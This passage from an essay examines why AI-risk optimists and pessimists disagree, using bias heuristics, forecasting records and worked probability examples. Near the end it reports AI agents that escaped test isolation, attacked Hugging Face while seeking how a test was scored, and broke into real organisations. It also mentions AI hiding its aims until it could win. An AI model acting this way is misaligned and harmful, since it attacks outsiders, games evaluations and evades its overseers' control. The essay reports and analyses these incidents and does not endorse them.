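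The beliefs in the network also depend heavily on one another. A system with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off, and a system we can always switch off is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One disagreement about whether AI will have goals could therefore produce most of the pattern.

Opinions on less closely related matters didn't follow the same division. Field's respondents mostly agreed that some AI systems may deserve moral concern for their own sake, and this belief correlated only weakly with the others. People in industry were slightly firmer than safety researchers in rejecting the claim that safety work wastes time, but both groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance.

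Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research explains some of the scepticism. Of the experts who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This is some evidence that learning about safety research makes people more pessimistic, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about safety. Field randomly assigned his respondents short readings, some of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and found little change in their opinions. A single excerpt is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the result doesn't support the claim that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments.

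### How honest disagreement can spread

A few disagreements could also have produced the many others between the two camps. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones and judged 82% of the pairs contradictory, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs. So pessimists and optimists on this podcast were at least partly talking about the same things.

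However, some of those contradictions depend on others. Koçak and colleagues distinguish root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled the root. One of their examples compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe below 1%, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree mainly about questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

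Joshi's challenge is much weaker if two or three root disagreements like these explain most of what divides the camps. The numbers are tentative, because AI models did most of the analysis and podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. But counting root disagreements is a better way to apply Joshi's argument than counting every topic on which the camps differ.

Disagreement on one question can also spread to an unrelated one. Dellsén's *Interthematic Polarization* argues that this can happen even when each person reasons well. Suppose Ann believes that AGI is near and Ben believes it is far away. Ann thinks Ben must have reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence. Either could affect his other opinions, so when Ben says that corrigibility will be easy, she gives his view less weight than she would if he shared her timelines. Ben discounts her views for the same reason.

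Ann and Ben will each end up listening mainly to people who already agree with them about timelines. If each group also happens to have its own view on corrigibility, Ann and Ben will come to disagree about that as well, and then about governance. After enough rounds of this, two camps will disagree about many independent questions, although nobody set out to defend a side. Dellsén concludes that this kind of polarisation may be a failure of the social structures in which people form beliefs, and not necessarily of the people themselves.

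His argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from the existence of camps that their members are irrational, but it does much less to show that the members are right. If Ann's first belief was wrong, it also led her to trust the wrong people about everything else, and their agreement with her will feel like confirmation. Her nine answers may all depend on one guess about whom to believe.

### A third camp

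In Hedden's model, if nothing else distinguishes the camps, a person's confidence in an answer should roughly equal the proportion of camps that give it. This is hard to apply to AI because the optimists aren't a single camp. Yglesias pointed out that many of them simply doubt superintelligence.

Sceptics here are people who doubt that anyone will build AGI soon, and enthusiasts are people who expect it soon and think it will be safe. Koçak and colleagues also mention critics who see talk of existential risk as a diversion from nearer problems such as job losses and misinformation, a view many sceptics share. Enthusiasts agree with pessimists that AGI is near and with sceptics that it won't kill everyone.

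The table shows how confident Hedden's rule would make us in two claims, depending on which camps we count.

| Camps counted | AGI will come soon | Catastrophe is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists and enthusiasts | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| Pessimists, enthusiasts and sceptics | 67% | 33% |
| The same three, with pessimists divided into two camps | 75% | 50% |

In the last row, the pessimists have split into those who want to halt AI development and those who want careful companies to continue it. This raises the figure for catastrophe from 33% to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about whether AI is dangerous. An optimist could lower it again by dividing the sceptics into those who criticise technology companies and those who admire them. The rule can't be measuring evidence, because either side can move the figure in its favour by splitting into more camps.

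It is better to count the independent sources of an answer. Suppose pessimists, enthusiasts and sceptics each formed their view of timelines separately, and each had a 60% chance of being right. If the pessimists and enthusiasts say AGI will come soon and the sceptics disagree, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If the pessimists then split over policy but still rely on the same forecasts, the probability stays at 60%. It would rise to about 69% only if the two halves had reached their timelines independently. Likewise, a camp of 10,000 people who all took their timelines from one forecaster counts as a single source.

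A third camp also weakens the charge of anti-reliability. Suppose the pessimists are right about all nine questions. The enthusiasts might agree with them on timelines, takeoff and two other questions, while the sceptics agree with them on governance and on two or three questions about current AI methods. Each rival camp would be right about roughly half the questions, which is no worse than guessing. Joshi thinks his argument survives when there are more than two camps, provided they disagree about enough issues. With these three camps, a pessimist would have to explain only why the sceptics all make the same mistakes, not why they are wrong so often.

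## Telling bias from knowledge and deciding how far to adjust

A pessimist whose nine answers all came from a gloomy temperament could still be right about every one. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy, and accepting a claim on the same grounds is the same mistake. If an oil company employee adds up the cost of a wind farm, the employee's salary doesn't change the correct total, and anyone can check the sum.

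Testimony is different because we rely on it without checking. Suppose an honest expert would call AI dangerous 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. Their warning multiplies the odds of danger by four. A biased expert who would give the warning 95% of the time either way leaves the odds unchanged. The biased warning isn't evidence of safety either, so learning of the bias should return us to the odds we held before the warning, not to lower ones.

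Most writing about AI risk combines reasoning with premises that readers take on trust. For example, a pessimist may reason soundly from the premise that current training methods can't give an AI reliable values, while the reader takes that premise on trust. The discount for bias applies only to the premise.

Insiders can reply that what looks like bias is knowledge. Lewis suggested three tests to tell the two apart: how well insiders do on related questions, which way careful people change their minds, and whether the order in which people encountered the ideas predicts their beliefs.

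### Success on related questions

If insiders know more than outsiders, they should be better at predicting events in their field, including shifts in general opinion. To test this for AI risk, we would need pessimists, optimists and sceptics to give dated probabilities for the same questions. Some such records exist, but they mostly concern how fast AI improves.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has one of the most detailed forecasting records. Its founder, Kokotajlo, published an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed, though a co-author of *AI 2027* wrote that description.

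The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the best score on a coding benchmark rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In July 2026 the group added that the overall pace was "more like 75%", and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%.

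The group got 65% by averaging its results by category. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally would have given its forecast a better score, 75%. The group was right to average by category, because predictions that depend on one trend aren't separate successes. Suppose a knowledgeable person gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and a guesser gets 50%. The knowledgeable person is then about 110 times as likely as the guesser to get ten out of ten, but only about 2.6 times as likely if all ten answers depend on just two facts.

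The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Someone who is gloomy about timelines would keep expecting AI to improve sooner than it does, and most of the errors in *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 were of this kind. The group's next big error was expecting AI to improve later than it did.

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's own contribution was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, putting this speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive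 model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Cotra made a similar error in her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found she had estimated algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was 200%, and that her smaller errors were in the same direction. This underestimate made advanced AI look further away than it was. People who worry about AI have therefore made large errors in both directions, which is hard to explain by pessimism alone.

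Experts who are less worried about AI may err more consistently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to give less weight to these experts when they say AGI is far away, but it doesn't prove they are biased, since anyone who cautiously extended the older, slower trend would have made the same mistake.

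The same group can err in different directions on different questions. In the 2025 survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

Some ways of recording forecasts make this sort of error easier to see. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains two predictions for each of five kinds of task, an easy one given an 80% chance of coming true that year and a hard one given a 20% chance. If the forecaster has good judgement, about four of the five easy predictions and one of the five hard ones should come true. If they overrate AI, too many easy predictions will fail, and if they underrate it, too many hard ones will succeed. A success rate alone is less useful.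 The annual State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 graded forecasts as correct, which is an impressive record if the forecasts were unlikely to come true but a poor one if they were likely to.

The forecasts that matter most are still open. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It marks him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a durable advantage, but lists his prediction of AGI by 2027 as open and his prediction of an intelligence explosion as pending.

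Claims about alignment are even harder to grade. Another commenter on the *AI 2027* grading pointed out that we can score predictions about benchmarks and revenue, whereas "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". Someone who predicts benchmarks well has shown some knowledge of timelines and perhaps takeoff, but may know no more than anyone else about corrigibility.

### Inside knowledge that outsiders can't check

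The METR investigation gives some support to the claim that insiders know more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models. Employees who warned that progress was speeding up had seen evidence that the public hadn't.

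Employees' estimates of their own productivity need care. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. It estimated the company's speedup at a factor of about two, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the real improvement could be smaller.

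Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR. They have a good reason to, because according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful or fearful thinking is a poor explanation for its finding one.

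### Which way careful people change their minds

Lewis's second test is to look at which views good thinkers come to hold. If careful people who start out supporting the opera tend to switch to malaria charities, that counts against the opera and against the idea that its supporters have special knowledge.

For AI risk, we would need to follow the same people for years, including those who lose interest and leave the field. We would also need to measure how carefully they think without relying on their views about AI, for example by their accuracy in forecasting elections or wars. If we counted people as careful because they agreed with us, careful people would always seem to be moving toward our view.

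The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest. Its superforecasters earned that name by forecasting other subjects, and in 2026 it repeated a question first asked in the summer of 2025. But we couldn't infer from a change in their forecasts of AI progress how their views on corrigibility or governance are changing, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable record for those questions.

We do have some individuals' forecasting histories. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025. Then, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August 2026, he gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the METR investigation, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027,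 unless people deliberately slowed down. Shifts in both directions suggest the group is following the evidence.

Mowshowitz wrote that the METR result didn't surprise him and that anyone who made a major update because of it had been mistaken before. He may be right, but it's hard to check whether someone was surprised unless they wrote down a number beforehand. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His number was too low, but we can learn more about his judgement from it than from a correct feeling that nobody recorded.

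### The order in which people met the ideas

Two people who have read the same arguments should reach similar conclusions regardless of the order they read them in. If those who read the case for catastrophe first are much more pessimistic than those who read the replies first, then something besides the arguments is affecting one group or both.

This would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could give 400 newcomers the best pessimistic essay and the best optimistic one, and have half of them read the pessimistic essay first. If 60% of that half ended up thinking catastrophe was likely, compared with 40% of the other half, the reading order would account for the 20-point difference, though the result wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

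Nobody appears to have done this for AI risk. Field assigned readings at random, but only to test whether an excerpt changes opinions. We could ask researchers whether they first encountered AI as a danger or as a technology they enjoyed building, but they weren't assigned to one or the other. Anxious people may seek out the warnings first, in which case temperament would explain both what they encountered first and what they believe.

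### Results that should have moved each side

We can also compare people's beliefs with later events. The AI incidents of 2026 bear on Heninger's sixth question, whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones. METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

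These incidents support the hopeful answer, since some visible failures have now come before any catastrophe. They are fair examples of alignment failure because the agents did something harmful that their developers didn't want, attacking outsiders for the sake of a hacking test. A pessimist could blame the test's containment instead, but a better objection is that these failures may not resemble the one that matters, since a system that hid its aims until it could win would still give no warning.

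*AI 2027* predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project names Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, though users had prompted some of it. Here the scenario may have been too pessimistic about whether people would get warnings, because it expected AI systems to behave better than they did.

The incidents also test the belief that early warnings won't improve anyone's behaviour, which Korzekwa listed among the gloomy views. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The claim that nobody would react now looks wrong, though people may still react too little.

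| Result | Who should have moved | Which way |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in 2025 fell short of the pace in *AI 2027* | People who expected AGI by 2027 | Towards later timelines |
| Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed | People who expected AGI to take many decades | Towards earlier timelines |
| AI agents attacked outside organisations | Pessimists who expected no early failures | More hopeful about warnings |
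| The same attacks | Optimists who expected AI to stay within its instructions | Gloomier about control |
| China's government had apparently not merged its AI projects by August 2026 | Pessimists who expected it to by then | More hopeful about the race with China |
| The top American companies were within about two months of one another | People who expected a leader with room to slow down | Gloomier about governance |

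The last two rows are errors in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by the middle of 2026 and that the top American company would have a lead of three to nine months. One prediction was too gloomy and the other too hopeful.

Poor propagation is easier to spot once we know which results should have mattered. Suppose an optimist gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 30% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, which makes a risk of 3%. If the METR result persuades them to raise the first figure to 30%, their estimate of the risk should rise to 9%. If it stays at 3%, they have lowered the second figure from 30% to 10% just when keeping it would have tripled their risk estimate, and they should be able to say what they newly learned about safety to justify that.

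A pessimist can make the same mistake. For example, one might have expected an 85% risk of catastrophe without early warnings and a 70% risk with them, and thought warnings had a one in three chance of appearing. Their overall p(doom) was then 80%. Now that warnings have appeared, it should be 70%. If they stay at 80%, they might argue that they also learned from the warnings that AI is harder to control than they had thought, and that the two effects cancel out. This is reasonable if they can say roughly how large each effect is, but it would be less convincing if they responded the same way to every piece of good news.

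The AI Futures Project now considers a pause, or at least a much slower pace, "incredibly urgent" if AI can replace human researchers in 2027. That conclusion fits its new timelines. We could test whether the timelines led to it by checking if the group's proposals became less urgent when its timelines lengthened in 2025.

### How far to adjust

If we know roughly how likely an expert is to be biased, we can easily calculate how far to trust them. Suppose a reader's p(doom) is 10%, and an expert who has given nine gloomy answers tells them that catastrophe is likely. The reader would move to 80% if they fully trusted the expert, and stay at 10% if they learned that the expert was biased. They should settle on an average of 80% and 10%, weighted by how likely the expert is to be trustworthy or biased.

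The earlier calculation gave a 34% chance of bias if the nine answers had a common cause and a 95% chance if the questions were independent. The reader's new estimate is then 0.66 × 80% + 0.34 × 10%, or about 56%, in the first case and 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 14%, in the second. A reader who can't decide between the two assumptions, and so puts the chance of bias at about 50%, should end up at 45%.

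Even a one in three chance that the expert is biased should leave the reader far more worried than before. The same arithmetic applies to an optimist who would move the reader from 10% to 1% if the reader were sure the optimist was unbiased. With a 34% chance of bias, the reader should drop to about 4%, and with a 95% chance, they should stay close to 10%.

The calculation assumes that a biased expert teaches the reader nothing, which is often too harsh. Suppose the reader works through the expert's arguments and decides that they would justify 50% no matter who made them. The lower figure is then 50% instead of 10%, and the two results become about 70% and 52%, so the expert's bias matters much less.

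The discount should also be applied only once. Someone who already suspected the expert when choosing the 80% has allowed for some of the bias, and averaging as well would count that part twice. Evidence from Lewis's tests should inform the estimate of the chance of bias, as should sacrifices such as giving up a well-paid job, which make some motives less likely.

People can use the same method on themselves. A pessimist who puts the risk at 60%, but would have put it at 10% without a gloomy temperament, and who sees a 34% chance that temperament produced their answers, should come down to about 43%. The 34% is hard to choose honestly, since most people think they are less biased than others. It helps to use the figure they would give a stranger with the same nine answers. Better still, they can answer each crux separately, as Heninger recommended.

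### Misuses of the heuristic

Optimists and pessimists about AI can easily accuse each other of bias. A pessimist says that an optimist wants to get rich, and the optimist says that the pessimist enjoys feeling important, but neither has given any evidence about the risk from AI. Explaining why someone is wrong makes sense only after showing that they are wrong. C. S. Lewis made this point in 1941 by inventing a character named Ezekiel Bulver to mock people who assume that an opponent is wrong and skip straight to explaining how he came to believe it.

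Judgements of bias can also be circular. If an optimist thinks a pessimist must be biased mainly because the pessimist's answers seem so wrong, the charge of bias adds nothing to the disagreement. Gregory Lewis recommended that Eleanor usually keep talking to Oliver, because she might be wrong about his bias, and he may know something useful even if he is biased. Ignoring a partisan is more defensible when time is short and a less partisan source is available.

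Testing only one's opponents is a subtler misuse, because every step can look fair. A pessimist might explain their own nine gloomy answers by a common cause, but treat an optimist's nine hopeful answers as independent. The pessimist then gets a 34% chance of bias and the optimist a 95% chance, even though their answers are equally uniform. The reader in the example would move to 56% in response to the pessimist and almost ignore the optimist. Anyone who uses the heuristic should score their own answers first and allow opponents a common cause on the same terms.

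Some people may respond to the heuristic by adopting a contrary belief to look balanced. A pessimist with eight gloomy answers might decide that corrigibility is probably fine, because one exception makes a person look much less biased. This can greatly distort an estimate. If catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 73%. Lowering one of them to 50% without any new evidence about AI reduces the risk to about 41%. The pessimist would do better to keep the 90% and name the best evidence against it.
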